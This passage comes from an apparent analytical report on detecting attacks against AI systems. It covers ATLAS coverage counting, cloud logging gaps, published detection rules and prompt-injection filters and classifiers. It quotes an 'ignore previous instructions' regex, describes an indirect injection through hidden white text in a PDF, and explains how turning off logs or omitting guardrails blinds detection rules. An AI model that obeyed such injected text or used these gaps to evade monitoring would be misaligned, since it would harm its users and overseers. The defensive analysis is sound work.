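MITRE's entry for jailbreaks lists nine common strategies, including role play, fictional stories, encoded text and conversations that start harmlessly and escalate. It also mentions programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. All of these fall under one technique. A rule that searches for "ignore previous instructions" detects one of the nine strategies, but it fills the same cell in the ATLAS matrix as a set of rules that detects them all. A rule that checks one prompt at a time would not reliably catch the escalating conversations, because each message may look harmless.

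Some techniques are so broad that a rule for them would match nearly all use. "AI model inference API access" (AML.T0040) means legitimate access to a model's interface, which every customer has. "AI-enabled product or service" (AML.T0047) means using a product that contains a model, which includes asking the booking assistant about a flight. These entries help an analyst describe the early part of an attack, but it makes little sense to include them in a coverage total, where a team could mark both as covered with one rule for unusual logins.

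The newer agent techniques tend to be more specific. "Credentials from AI agent configuration" (AML.T0083) covers an attacker taking passwords or keys from an agent's settings. A team can write a rule for this by checking which programs normally read those files. But a company may not record who reads its settings files, as the travel company discovered in its purple-team exercise.

### Advice on prevention, not detection

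ATLAS has no counterpart to ATT&CK's detection strategies and analytics. Its technique entries have fields for a description, the types of AI system affected, any matching ATT&CK technique and the maturity label, but none for detection. The README for MITRE's *ATLAS Data* lists the catalogue's contents as tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies.

The mitigations in ATLAS are mostly preventive. In its OpenClaw analysis, MITRE recommended guardrails (filters on a model's input or output) against indirect prompt injection, along with limits on the tools an agent may use after reading untrusted text. One mitigation, "AI telemetry logging", is closer to detection, and MITRE recommended it in the same analysis for attacks on an agent's memory. A detection rule needs a log to search, but the team still has to decide what to search for.

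When MITRE mentions detection in its descriptions, it often warns that detection will be difficult. For example, it notes that services that resell access to AI models spread their traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to pick out.

Because of this gap, rules from two teams may have the same ATLAS label but little else in common. Two teams that label rules for a Windows technique can at least start from the same MITRE analytic, but for an AI technique each team has to invent its own.

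### Using ATLAS together with ATT&CK

MITRE responds to several of these criticisms by saying that ATLAS was never meant to be used alone. Cunningham and Dotter write that traditional security models "remain essential" but don't fully capture the attack paths that AI creates. Combining ATLAS with a traditional model works well for theft of access. NIST's 2025 index doesn't cover stolen API keys, but ATLAS covers them under "valid accounts" (AML.T0012), which points to the ATT&CK technique of the same name (T1078), so the team can use ATT&CK's detection advice for stolen logins. In March 2026, MITRE also added the reselling services to ATLAS as "AI service proxies" (AML.T0008.005), with a note that some of them sell access to stolen accounts.

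MITRE has also been adding AI-related material to ATT&CK. Text from v19, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes attackers using invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails and documents. In v20, MITRE expanded ATT&CK's coverage of techniques that target or use AI, and added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems as a case. This appears to be the intrusion described in Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, in which an unknown attacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI against several government organisations and a water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. ATT&CK is the right catalogue for this intrusion because the targets were ordinary networks.

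Borrowing detection strategies from ATT&CK works less well for techniques specific to language models. In the July release, "LLM prompt injection" and "AI agent tool invocation" have no matching ATT&CK technique, so there is no strategy to borrow. Combining the two catalogues also helps little with harmful use outside hacking, since neither describes what propaganda requests look like to a provider.

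A team that adds its totals for ATLAS and ATT&CK together will also count some techniques twice, since one rule for stolen logins can cover a technique in both. The tactics no longer match either, because ATLAS still had "defense evasion" in July, three months after ATT&CK split that tactic in two.

### Thirteen of sixteen tactics

Expel, a company that monitors customers' systems for attacks, says its rules cover 13 of the 16 ATLAS tactics. Crone (2026), in *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS*, describes the other three ("reconnaissance", "resource development" and "AI attack staging") as "structural zeros". Attackers do this work outside the target's systems, by reading about the target, acquiring tools or training a proxy model, so a security operations center has no logs of it.

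This is mostly right, and it is more candid than filling the cells with weak checks, as Promptfoo's preset does for "resource development". But Crone goes too far in claiming that no SOC could detect any of it. Three ATLAS entries describe contact with the victim:

- In "active scanning" (AML.T0006), an attacker probes the victim's systems, for instance by emailing a company and checking whether the reply seems to come from an AI agent.
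- In "black-box optimization" (AML.T0043.001), an attacker refines a malicious input by sending many versions to the target. MITRE notes that the victim may be monitoring the interface.
- In "train proxy via replication" (AML.T0005.001), an attacker builds a substitute from the answers to repeated queries.

A SOC with the right logs could see all three. Telling them apart from normal use would be hard, especially for the emails, but that difficulty doesn't make them structural blind spots. It would be reasonable to write a rule for a burst of thousands of similar queries from one account.

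The count of 13 tactics is also less informative than it seems. Expel gives each rule one primary technique, based on the behaviour the rule detects rather than the intent an analyst suspects. This sensible policy avoids cases like the Splunk rule with six labels, but another company could follow it, write just one rule for each of the 13 tactics, and reach the same count.

| What the company counts | Covered | Total | Coverage |
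|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics a SOC could see, by Expel's reasoning | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| All tactics | 13 | 16 | 81% |
| Techniques in the May 2026 release | At most 13 | 101 | At most 13% |

"At most" is necessary because a technique can serve several tactics. MITRE links jailbreaks to both "defense evasion" and "privilege escalation", so one jailbreak rule might fill two columns and reduce the number of techniques to 12. That rule would also miss most jailbreaks if it searched only for "ignore previous instructions".

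Expel surely has more than 13 rules, and the one Crone describes in detail is better than a phrase search. In her example, an employee uploads a supplier's PDF to an assistant. The file contains instructions in tiny white text to find anything that contains passwords or keys, and the assistant follows them. The rule looks for instructions that the user never typed, followed by a search unrelated to the user's request. Expel labels the alert with indirect prompt injection and then tool misuse, so an analyst who has never seen such an attack can look up both.

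That rule needs the text of prompts and a record of tool calls. Expel gets them through a connection to Anthropic's Claude that was in early access when Crone wrote in August 2026. A customer whose assistant doesn't supply those logs couldn't use the rule, but Expel's count of 13 tactics would stay the same. Expel's software shows customers the ATLAS label on each rule, so they can count the techniques themselves and check which rules have logs to search.

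## What AI systems log and what published rules look for

Many assistants' logs lack the prompts that Expel's rule needs, because cloud platforms leave prompts out of a customer's logs until the customer asks for them. A company can therefore install every published rule for AI attacks and still lack the records that many of those rules search.

### Six kinds of record

A deployed language model can produce six kinds of record. Several include token counts, which give the length of a request and its answer in tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers bill for.

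| Record | Example | Who holds it | Abuse it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and settings changes | Somebody deletes a content filter | The cloud platform, which shows it to the customer | Stolen accounts, sabotaged safeguards |
| Request metadata and token counts | The key, time, network address and size of a request | The platform and the company's own gateway | Use of a stolen key, attempts to run up costs |
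| Filter verdicts | A filter blocked a prompt as violent | Whoever runs the filter | Repeated, clumsy jailbreaks |
| Prompts and outputs | The text of a conversation | The provider, and the company if it stores a copy | Successful jailbreaks, planted instructions, harmful use |
| Tool calls | The assistant sent an email | The company's application or agent platform | Injections that led to an action |
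| Host and gateway activity | The gateway program started a command shell | The company that runs the machine | Break-ins, theft of stored keys |

Control-plane logs record account changes and request metadata, while content-plane logs record prompts, outputs and tool calls. Filter verdicts fall between the two because they describe a prompt but don't have to include it. Host activity logs come from the same security software that monitors any other server.

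### What three platforms record by default

Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI all let companies rent models. All three record settings changes automatically, but customers must do some setup to get a log of prompts.

| Record | Amazon Bedrock | Azure OpenAI | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings changes | On | On | On, and the customer can't turn it off |
| Metadata for each request | On at one web address, off at another | Off, though usage totals are on | The customer has to enable it |
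| Prompts and outputs | Off | Not in the built-in logs | Off |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, records activity in a log called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the log entry for an ordinary model call includes the caller's identity, network address and choice of model, but not the prompt. Calls to agents and the results of Bedrock's content filters, called guardrails, appear only if the customer turns on "data events", which cost extra. By default, CloudTrail also omits the requests that agents send to tools through AWS's agent gateway.

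The prompts themselves go into a separate invocation log. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the customer has to turn this log on, choose where to store it, and select which data types to include: text, images, embeddings (numerical versions of a text) or video.

Azure keeps no request logs until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting", according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* as of June 2025. These logs don't contain prompts or answers. Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration* recommends Microsoft's API Management for more advanced logging.

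Google divides the evidence among several logs. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information* describes the log of settings changes. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* compares three request logs, one with the caller's network address, another with token counts but no address, and a third with prompts and answers. A rule that looks for a jump in usage from a new address has to combine the first two request logs. The third contains only a sample of requests and, as Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* notes, is off until the customer configures it. Sampling weakens any rule that counts repeated attempts. If a company logged one request in ten and an attacker sent five jailbreak prompts, the chance that at least two were logged would be about 8%.

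### How records go missing

Bedrock's logs can miss model calls even when they are turned on. Bedrock has a second web address for these calls, `bedrock-mantle`, which accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI's and Anthropic's software uses. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, model calls there are data events, which CloudTrail doesn't record by default. The invocation log doesn't capture them at all. If a developer at the travel company switched the booking assistant to this address, the SOC could lose both the prompts and the request metadata even if nobody changed a log setting.

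Turning on data events would recover the metadata, but existing rules might still miss it. Events from the second address have a different source name, and AWS warns that searches for the usual name won't find them. The marker that shows whether a caller used an API key is also in a different part of the record.

Other gaps come from how AWS stores prompts:

- **Region.** The customer turns on the invocation log separately for each region, meaning each group of data centres. An intruder who calls a model in a region the company never uses may leave no prompts in its logs.
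- **Length.** AWS puts any request or answer over 100 kilobytes in a separate file and leaves only a reference in the log. A rule that searches log entries won't see an instruction hidden in a very long document.
- **Type of data.** If a company leaves text out of the log for privacy, its rules for prompts have nothing to search. One of Elastic's rules, detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials*, states this requirement in its setup notes.

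Privacy is a good reason to limit prompt logs, because they contain whatever people typed, including passwords. A short retention period is a compromise. If a company deletes prompts after a day, a rule that examines the last hour still works, but an investigator can't check what an attacker asked last month. The provider may keep its own copy for longer, depending on the contract, but the customer's rules can't search it.

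The platform can also change what it records. Sysdig's *Bedrock Slip* found that CloudTrail included an error code and message when Bedrock rejected certain malformed requests, but only until 8 July 2024. AWS told Sysdig in November that the change was intended but not yet documented. An attacker can use a malformed request to check whether a stolen key works, so a rule that searched for those error codes could have stopped working that summer without warning.

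Each of these gaps is a structural blind spot until it is fixed, and the travel company can fix most of them by turning on a log or paying for data events.

### A rule for repeated guardrail violations

One of Elastic's published detection rules, *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024), resembles the blocked-prompt rule for the travel company's gateway. It searches the Bedrock invocation log for requests that violated a guardrail. A guardrail can block hate speech, violence, personal data or any topic a company chooses to ban.

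The rule selects requests whose `gen_ai.compliance.violation_detected` field is true, counts them for each combination of user, model and AWS account, and raises an alert if any count is above one. It runs every ten minutes and searches the previous sixty. Two violations up to fifty minutes apart will appear together in at least one search if the log arrives promptly, but two that are more than an hour apart never will.

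Elastic rates the alert as medium severity, with a risk score of 47 out of 100, and labels it with two ATLAS techniques, prompt injection (T0051) and jailbreak (T0054). The evidence doesn't support labels this specific. If the guardrail blocks personal data, for example, a customer who types an email address into the assistant twice could trigger an alert labelled as a jailbreak. Elastic also has narrower rules for repeated blocks of one type, including one for a prompt-attack category, according to detection.fyi, a site that republishes public rules.

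Elastic says false alarms can come from users who misunderstand what the system allows or from guardrails that are too strict, and it tells analysts to check whether the user was testing a new model or policy. A more common cause may be the way the rule identifies users. A web application often calls Bedrock under one identity for all its customers, so two rude customers in the same hour would look like one persistent attacker. If the travel company's guardrail wrongly flagged an average of three messages an hour, the chance of at least two in any hour would be about 80%. An analyst would get alerts in most hours, with the booking assistant listed as the suspect each time.

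If the invocation log is off, the search finds no events and the rule never raises an alert. The same happens if the log is on but the company hasn't set up a guardrail, because there are no violations to find. In both cases the rule's two cells on the ATLAS heatmap stay filled.

Someone with a stolen key can also call the model directly and leave the guardrail out of the request, unless the company enforces one on every call. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* counts requests that have no guardrail and raises an alert above five. Elastic describes a one-minute window, but the query groups its count only by user, so it counts all of a user's requests without a guardrail in the period it searches. A busy application without a guardrail would trigger it constantly. This rule also depends on the invocation log.

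A company that doesn't want to store prompts could instead turn on CloudTrail data events for guardrail verdicts and rewrite Elastic's rule to count them. AWS's sample record of such an event gives the category, the filter's confidence and the action taken, but not the prompt. Analysts would lack the text they need to judge an alert, but they could still see that somebody repeatedly triggered the filter.

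### Rules that watch the settings

An intruder has a good reason to turn off the invocation log, because doing so disables every rule that searches it. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* presents Elastic's rule for detecting this. The rule uses CloudTrail, a separate log, so it still works after the invocation log stops. But it can't alert a company that never turned the invocation log on, because there is no event to match.

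Two similar rules from Elastic monitor other safeguards. *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* covers the content filters, and *AWS Bedrock Automated Reasoning Safety Policy Tampering* (2026) covers a feature that checks a model's answers against formal rules. Engineers also change these settings in ordinary work, so an analyst has to find out whether someone approved the change.

The strongest control-plane rules match events that have no legitimate cause. When a customer creates a long-term Bedrock API key in AWS's web console, AWS also creates a user whose name starts with `BedrockAPIKey-`. Nobody is supposed to log in as this user. An intruder who adds a password or an ordinary access key to this user keeps access even after the company cancels the API key. Elastic has a rule that detects this step and knows of no legitimate process that produces it, so the rule's signal precision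 should be high.

Usage figures are harder to turn into rules. An early sample rule in Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic Advances LLM Security with Standardized Fields and Integrations* flags an AWS account that makes more than one request of over 8,000 tokens in a day. The example model call in AWS's current CloudTrail documentation has 18,694 input tokens, so two such calls from one account in a day would trigger the rule. CloudTrail also adds a second event when a streamed answer finishes, so a rule that counts calls will count each streamed call twice unless it excludes that event.

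### Counting the ATLAS labels on Elastic's rules

Elastic labels many of its AI rules with ATLAS techniques, so we can count the rules for each technique. The tally below covers 28 rules: 17 for Bedrock that detection.fyi listed in early October 2026, and 11 others, mostly older, for Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and AI tools on employees' computers. A sub-technique counts as its parent technique, and a rule counts once for each technique on its label. The total of 101 techniques comes from MITRE's May 2026 data file.

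| ATLAS technique | Rules |
|---|---|
| Valid accounts (T0012) | 8 |
| Jailbreak (T0054), cost harvesting (T0034), unsecured credentials (T0055) | 3 each |
| Prompt injection (T0051), evading a model (T0015), denial of service (T0029), access to a model's interface (T0040), agent tool invocation (T0053), changing an agent's configuration (T0081), data theft through an agent's tools (T0086), collecting credentials through an agent's tools (T0098) | 2 each |
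| Nine others, including poisoning the documents an assistant searches (T0070) and data leakage (T0057) | 1 each |
| The remaining 80 techniques | 0 |

The 28 rules cover 21 of 101 ATLAS techniques, or 21%. Elastic has published at least a dozen more AI rules outside this count, so the figure for its whole collection may be somewhat higher. Two of the 28 have no ATLAS label and so add nothing to the figure. One of them detects someone turning off the invocation log, which several other rules depend on.

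Of the 17 Bedrock rules, 15 need no prompt text. A Bedrock customer who forwarded CloudTrail's default events to its log system, and turned on nothing else, could run rules for 13 of the 21 techniques, mainly those involving accounts, settings and costs. The eight it could not run rules for include prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leakage. Both rules labelled with prompt injection need the invocation log and a guardrail, which the customer has to set up.

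The count also depends on how Elastic writes its labels. Older copies of the rules use `T0053` where the October listing uses `AML.T0053`. Software that compared the labels as plain text would count five techniques twice and report 26 instead of 21. The rule for credentials in prompts has the ATLAS label "LLM06", which isn't an ATLAS number and looks like an entry from OWASP's list. A search for rules tagged "LLM" also returns three that use a language model to help analysts sort ordinary alerts and don't detect attacks on AI.

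A rule's labels can change while the rule stays much the same. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Access Enabled or Entitlement Granted* (2026) detects someone unlocking a model that the account couldn't use before, which can be an early step in running up bills on a stolen account. The rule had no ATLAS labels in June and two by October, but its description was the same.

Other labels are questionable. Elastic's *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* (2025) uses T0044, which means full access to a model, including its parameters. Azure OpenAI customers can only send requests, so T0024, "exfiltration via the inference API", would fit better because it includes copying a model through its answers.

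Other vendors' rules are hard to count in the same way. Microsoft maps its Defender for AI alerts to ATT&CK instead of ATLAS. Sumo Logic, which also sells log-search software, maps its Bedrock reconnaissance rules only roughly to an ATLAS tactic. Soto's Splunk rules have technique labels, but they came from a test lab.

### Why the other cells are empty

The 80 techniques without a rule in the tally are empty for different reasons, and only some of them call for a new rule.

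Collecting more logs wouldn't fill the "no record" cells, because attackers train proxy models (T0005), test attacks on them (T0042) and acquire tools (T0016) mostly out of the victim's sight.

**Some techniques leave no clear signal.** Use of an "AI-enabled product or service" (T0047) leaves records, but an attacker's records look like any other user's. Some filled cells have the same problem. The cell for T0024 is filled by Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*, which looks for attempts to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Finding this out takes many queries, but Elastic warns that ordinary chatbots and automated agents will exceed any fixed threshold, and that reliable detection would require a statistical profile of each user.

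The technique "credentials from AI agent configuration" (T0083) should be detectable, but nobody has written a rule for it, and none of the 28 rules has its label. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* comes close, but it covers the reverse case, in which the AI tool itself opens other programs' passwords and keys. On Linux, that rule detects only file creation, because Elastic hasn't yet added events for file reads. A Linux version of the missing rule would therefore need a log of file reads first.

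### Attacks on AI gateways

Some attacks on AI systems leave traces that security teams have known how to detect for years. In August, Microsoft (2026) described three intrusions into servers that companies used to run AI applications. Each server stored valuable keys, and the attackers broke in through the software around the model.

The first was a model gateway running LiteLLM. Microsoft thinks the attackers probably combined two flaws to run commands on it without logging in. They read the program's environment (the settings a Linux program receives when it starts), which contained the provider keys and the database password. They used the password to copy more keys from the gateway's database. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner and added an SSH key that let them return.

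The second target was RAGFlow, which lets a model answer questions from a company's documents. The attackers changed its code so that the server sent them a copy of every new provider key a user entered. The third was Kestra, which runs automated workflows. Microsoft attributes that break-in to a flaw that let the attackers skip the login, after which they created a workflow that ran their commands. They then collected passwords from other programs on the same machine and started mining.

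Microsoft lists the alerts in its Defender products that correspond to each stage. Only one of them mentions AI.

| What the attackers did | Corresponding Defender alert |
|---|---|
| Made the AI application start a command shell | Suspicious shell execution from an AI workload process |
| Read keys from the running program | Suspicious process collected data from local system |
| Ran a program from a temporary folder | Suspicious process launched from a world-writable directory |
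| Added a key for later access | Suspicious addition of an SSH key |
| Mined cryptocurrency | Possible coin mining activity |
| Contacted a mining pool | Suspicious connection to cryptocurrency mining pool |

A company with ordinary monitoring on its Linux servers would therefore have had several chances to catch the LiteLLM and Kestra intrusions without any AI rules. Microsoft, which sells the product, doesn't say which alerts fired during the attacks or whether anyone responded to them.

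The case for ordinary rules is weaker in the RAGFlow intrusion. All three alerts that Microsoft lists for the final stage, the damage itself, concern cryptocurrency mining, and Microsoft found no miner there. Once the altered code was in place, each theft was an outgoing web request from a server that sends them all the time. The best chance to catch the intrusion came several days before the attackers ran any code, when they made the server contact an outside address that testers use to check for flaws. A rule for connections to such addresses could have given the company those days to respond.

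Microsoft also published searches that other companies can run. The most useful one finds LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra starting a shell, a download tool or Python with a command that refers to secrets or encoded data. A gateway that only passes on requests has little reason to do this. Misuse of Kestra is harder to detect because Kestra runs commands in normal use, so the search relies more on the wording of the command, which an attacker can change. Another search matches the network addresses the attackers used, which are even easier to replace.

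None of these rules would detect use of the stolen keys. An attacker with a provider key can call the provider directly from another computer, bypassing the company's gateway. The evidence is in the provider's request metadata, where the key appears with an unfamiliar network address. If the attacker instead takes a key that the gateway issued to one of its users, the requests pass through the gateway and the company can see them in its own logs.

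Microsoft labels the whole episode with ATT&CK techniques, such as exploiting a public-facing application (T1190) and resource hijacking (T1496), and gives no ATLAS technique IDs. A team with good rules for these steps could detect most of an attack on its AI gateway and still show no coverage of it on an ATLAS heatmap.

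## Rules that match the wording of prompts

Once a company stores prompts, the easiest rule to write is one that searches them for suspicious phrases. These rules are usually written as regular expressions, a notation that describes many strings in one line. The same patterns can block matching prompts before they reach a model.

### How a text pattern works

This short pattern matches a common form of prompt injection:

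```
(ignore|forget)\s+(all\s+)?(previous|earlier)\s+(instructions|rules)
```

The vertical bar means "or", `\s+` means one or more spaces, and the question mark makes "all" optional. The pattern matches 16 phrases (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), such as "forget all earlier rules". A longer version in Akav Labs' *atlas-detect 0.1.0*, an open-source rule set for language models, has more verbs and nouns and matches 720 phrases.

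That is still a tiny share of the ways to make the request. The program compares characters rather than meanings, and the words must appear in this order with nothing between them. Harmless requests are missed in the same way. If the travel company searched its chats for "refund" and "money back", it would miss a customer who writes that the airline still has her 400 euros and she wants them returned. The rule's author can add her phrase to the list afterwards, but other customers will phrase the request differently.

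Patterns also match harmless text. A customer might ask a booking assistant, "Does the new fare override previous rules on cancellation?", which matches the atlas-detect pattern. Akav Labs tries to limit such errors with a score, described in *We open-sourced our AI attack detection engine*. A match on a critical rule starts at 80 points. Several matches at once, a history of blocked requests or a very short message add points, and signs that the user is studying the subject take off 25. A critical match needs 50 points to block a prompt, so the engine would block the cancellation question. It would also block a student's question that quotes the attack phrase, which would still score 55 after the deduction.

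The company says the score cut false alarms from 30% in early versions to none in a test of 20 harmless queries. With only 20 queries, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate is 0% to 16%.

### Ninety-seven rules for sixteen tactics

Akav Labs advertises that atlas-detect detects 97 techniques across all 16 ATLAS tactics. It counts 111 techniques in ATLAS, so a team that installed the package could report 87% coverage even though the package reads only text.

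The rule for "active scanning" matches a word such as "scan" or "probe", then "model", "API" or "system", then a word such as "for". In ATLAS, the technique includes checking which of the victim's network ports are open, according to *Active Scanning*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences. A port scan leaves records in firewall logs and never produces a prompt, so the rule cannot detect it, but the technique's cell on the heatmap still turns green. The rule can match a request for help with a scan, perhaps of another company's network, or a developer's innocent question about testing.

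The rule for "verify attack" has the same problem, since it matches a prompt that asks whether a jailbreak works. Twenty of the 97 rules belong to the three tactics that Expel leaves empty because attackers do most of that work elsewhere.

The labels are also wrong. The patterns in *atlas-detect 0.1.0* give active scanning the number T0000, but its ATLAS number is T0006. T0000 belongs to MITRE D3FEND's *Search Open Technical Databases*, which covers attackers who read a company's published research. Comparing 16 of the package's numbers with MITRE's names for them produces 16 mismatches, including these:

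| Number | Name in atlas-detect | Name in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| T0000 | Active scanning | Search open technical databases |
| T0007 | RAG poisoning recon (planting text in the documents an assistant searches) | Discover AI artifacts |
| T0012 | LLM prompt crafting | Valid accounts |
| T0034 | Command and scripting interpreter | Cost harvesting |
| T0051 | Evade AI model | LLM prompt injection |

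These errors matter because heatmap software builds its maps from the technique numbers. A team checking whether it could detect stolen API keys would see "valid accounts" filled in because of a pattern that matches people asking a model to write a malicious prompt. The company's labels also vary between projects. In *I mapped all 84 MITRE ATLAS techniques to AI agent detection rules*, AKAVLABS gave prompt injection the number T0054, which is the ATLAS number for jailbreaks.

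Even the count of 97 is too high. Six technique names appear twice in the package, differing only in the tactic in brackets, which leaves at most 91.

InferenceWall, an open-source firewall for language models, has 100 rules, and its developer claims they cover 20 ATLAS techniques in 6 tactics. Uzy explains in *Your WAF thinks in ATT&CK. Your LLM app needs ATLAS* that InferenceWall, like Expel, labels each rule by what it detects, not by what the attacker wants. Uzy also advises buyers to ask vendors which techniques each rule covers. Akav Labs publishes its rules, so anyone can find these mistakes.

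### One rule set, 98% and 0%

Agent Threat Rules is a larger open project, with more than 400 text rules for AI agents. Cisco and Microsoft have built its rules into their tools. The project's README, reproduced on Socket's *agent-threat-rules* page, gives the recall of the whole set, measured in May 2026, on many collections of attacks.

| Test set | Samples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online, from Nvidia's testing tool garak | 650 | 98.0% |
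| HackAPrompt, from a prompt-injection contest | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| PINT, a prompt-injection benchmark | 850 | 63.2% |
| All of garak's attack types | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| PromptBench, reworded attacks | 3,280 | 0% |
| PromptInject, reworded attacks | 1,080 | 0% |

The project's package description advertises 97.1% recall on garak, which refers to the first row. A reader might easily take it for the fourth.

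Adam Lin, who maintains the project, said in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* that every rule in these tests had passed its own checks. These checks are examples that the rule must match or ignore, all chosen by the rule's author. Passing them shows that the pattern does what its author meant, which is a much weaker result than detecting attacks that somebody else wrote.

Adding rules has helped little on at least one benchmark. According to Agent Threat Rules' *Research*, the project's site reported a recall of 61.2% on PINT when it listed 100 rules. Recall is 63.2% with four times as many rules.

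The README also lists a false-alarm rate of 0% for nearly every test set, but most of the sets contain only attacks. The false-alarm rate can't be measured without harmless prompts, and the project records the missing value as zero.

### Four defences and 17 probes

A single coverage figure also hides which defence did the work. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to separate the defences by sending the same 17 test probes to four simulated chat services:

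- The first service had no defences.
- The second had only a phrase filter, made of eight regular expressions.
- The third had only budget limits. It capped the length of answers, allowed one model and accepted five requests a second from each network address.
- The fourth had the phrase filter and the budget limits. It also required a login to see its list of tools and removed passwords and personal data from text.

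The testing software tried each probe at several addresses on the service and recorded a finding each time it detected evidence of a weakness, so 17 probes could produce 40 findings. The categories come from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications.

| Weakness | Probes | No defences | Phrase filter | Budget limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
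| Tools open to anyone | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the system prompt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **40** | **25** | **6** | **0** |

Ten repetitions gave identical counts, because the simulated services always respond in the same way.

The third service had nothing that could recognise a jailbreak. Budget limits look like the best single defence in these results, and even seem to stop jailbreaks, because of how the probes were sent. All the probes came from one network address, and some sent several requests in quick succession, including one burst of ten. Once the rate limit tripped, the service returned an error and the software recorded no weakness. The probes for sensitive information needed several steps, and the limit stopped them before the step that would have caused the leak.

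The category appeared fixed, but the weakness remained. If the company later raised the limit for its best customers, the leak would return, and nobody would connect it to a change in a cost control. Maiorano had predicted that budget limits would not fix jailbreaks, disclosure or system-prompt leaks, but all three showed zero findings because the limit hid the weaknesses.

### The same probes in other words

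The first experiment also favored the phrase filter, because five of the six jailbreak probes use a trick that one of the filter's eight patterns describes. Maiorano then assembled a broader set of 60 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, reword each one five times, producing 300 variants.

The filter blocked 4 of the 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and 5 of the 100 reworded ones (5%), a drop of 15 percentage points. For attempts to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application gives its model, it blocked 2 of 8 originals (25%) and none of 40 variants. This 25-point drop depends on only two blocked prompts, and the 95% interval for the original rate is 7% to 59%. The starting rates may matter more than the drops, because the same filter had removed every jailbreak finding in the first experiment but let through 16 of the 20 original jailbreaks here.

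Rewording the prompts didn't weaken budget limits, but this test was unlikely to show any weakening. At first the limited service appeared to block at least 98% of prompts, because the rate limit rejected almost everything. After Maiorano slowed the requests down, it blocked none of the originals or variants. A cap on answer length works the same however an attacker phrases the request, so its resistance to rewording follows more from its design than from the measurement.

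Maiorano also put the real Gemini model behind the full set of defences, and the block rates were the same as for the phrase filter alone. He concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable in this set-up. That is doubtful because the test, like the filter, relied on fixed phrases. It counted an ordinary answer as a refusal only if it contained the words "cannot help with that", so if Gemini refused in other words, the test recorded a successful attack.

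The study has one author, and the simulated services mostly echo what they receive. Gemini wrote all the variants, and Maiorano checked whether 15 of the 300 still asked for the same thing. The figures count weaknesses, not alerts, so they don't show what a SOC would have noticed.

The software also scores how many attacks a network monitor could spot from error codes alone. The service with the phrase filter scored 0, and the one with budget limits scored 9. The filter sends its refusals as ordinary successful responses, so a SOC that collects only response codes can't tell when the filter has stopped an attack.

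### Classifiers on unfamiliar data

A trained classifier learns from thousands of labelled prompts, so it can recognise wording that no rule author wrote down. AMIDES applies the same idea to Windows commands. Prompt classifiers score almost perfectly in many published tests, but the test prompts often come from the same collections as the training data.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse classifiers detect attacks in datasets left out of their training. He gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it processed each prompt. On new prompts from familiar datasets, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.996, meaning that the classifier scored an attack above a harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of the training and tested on that one, the AUC fell to 0.912,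 so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

The likely cause is that 11 of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. A classifier can score well by learning what each collection looks like, for instance that text laid out like a company email is harmless. Another classifier that Fomin trained correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

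He also ran two classifiers from Meta on the same prompts:

| Classifier | Jailbreaks detected | Indirect injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Fomin's classifier, default setting | 71.2% | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Fomin's classifier, stricter setting | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

ProtectAI's classifier detected 8% of indirect injections, with a 4.2% false alarm rate. Deepset's detected 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. The comparison has two limitations: Fomin works for Zenity, a vendor in this market, and Llama Guard is meant to catch harmful requests, of which it detected 97.4%. It is still useful to a company that plans to install one of these products without adjusting it.

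One of the detectors in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) had an F1 above 0.98 on familiar data but flagged about a third of 872 harmless security-related prompts from public sources. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained had a threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on those prompts. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples but left most of them on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so a booking assistant would see a much lower false-alarm rate, though a help desk for security software might not.

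Changes of subject can also reduce recall. A detector that was nearly perfect elsewhere found only 43.5% of injections hidden in computer code.

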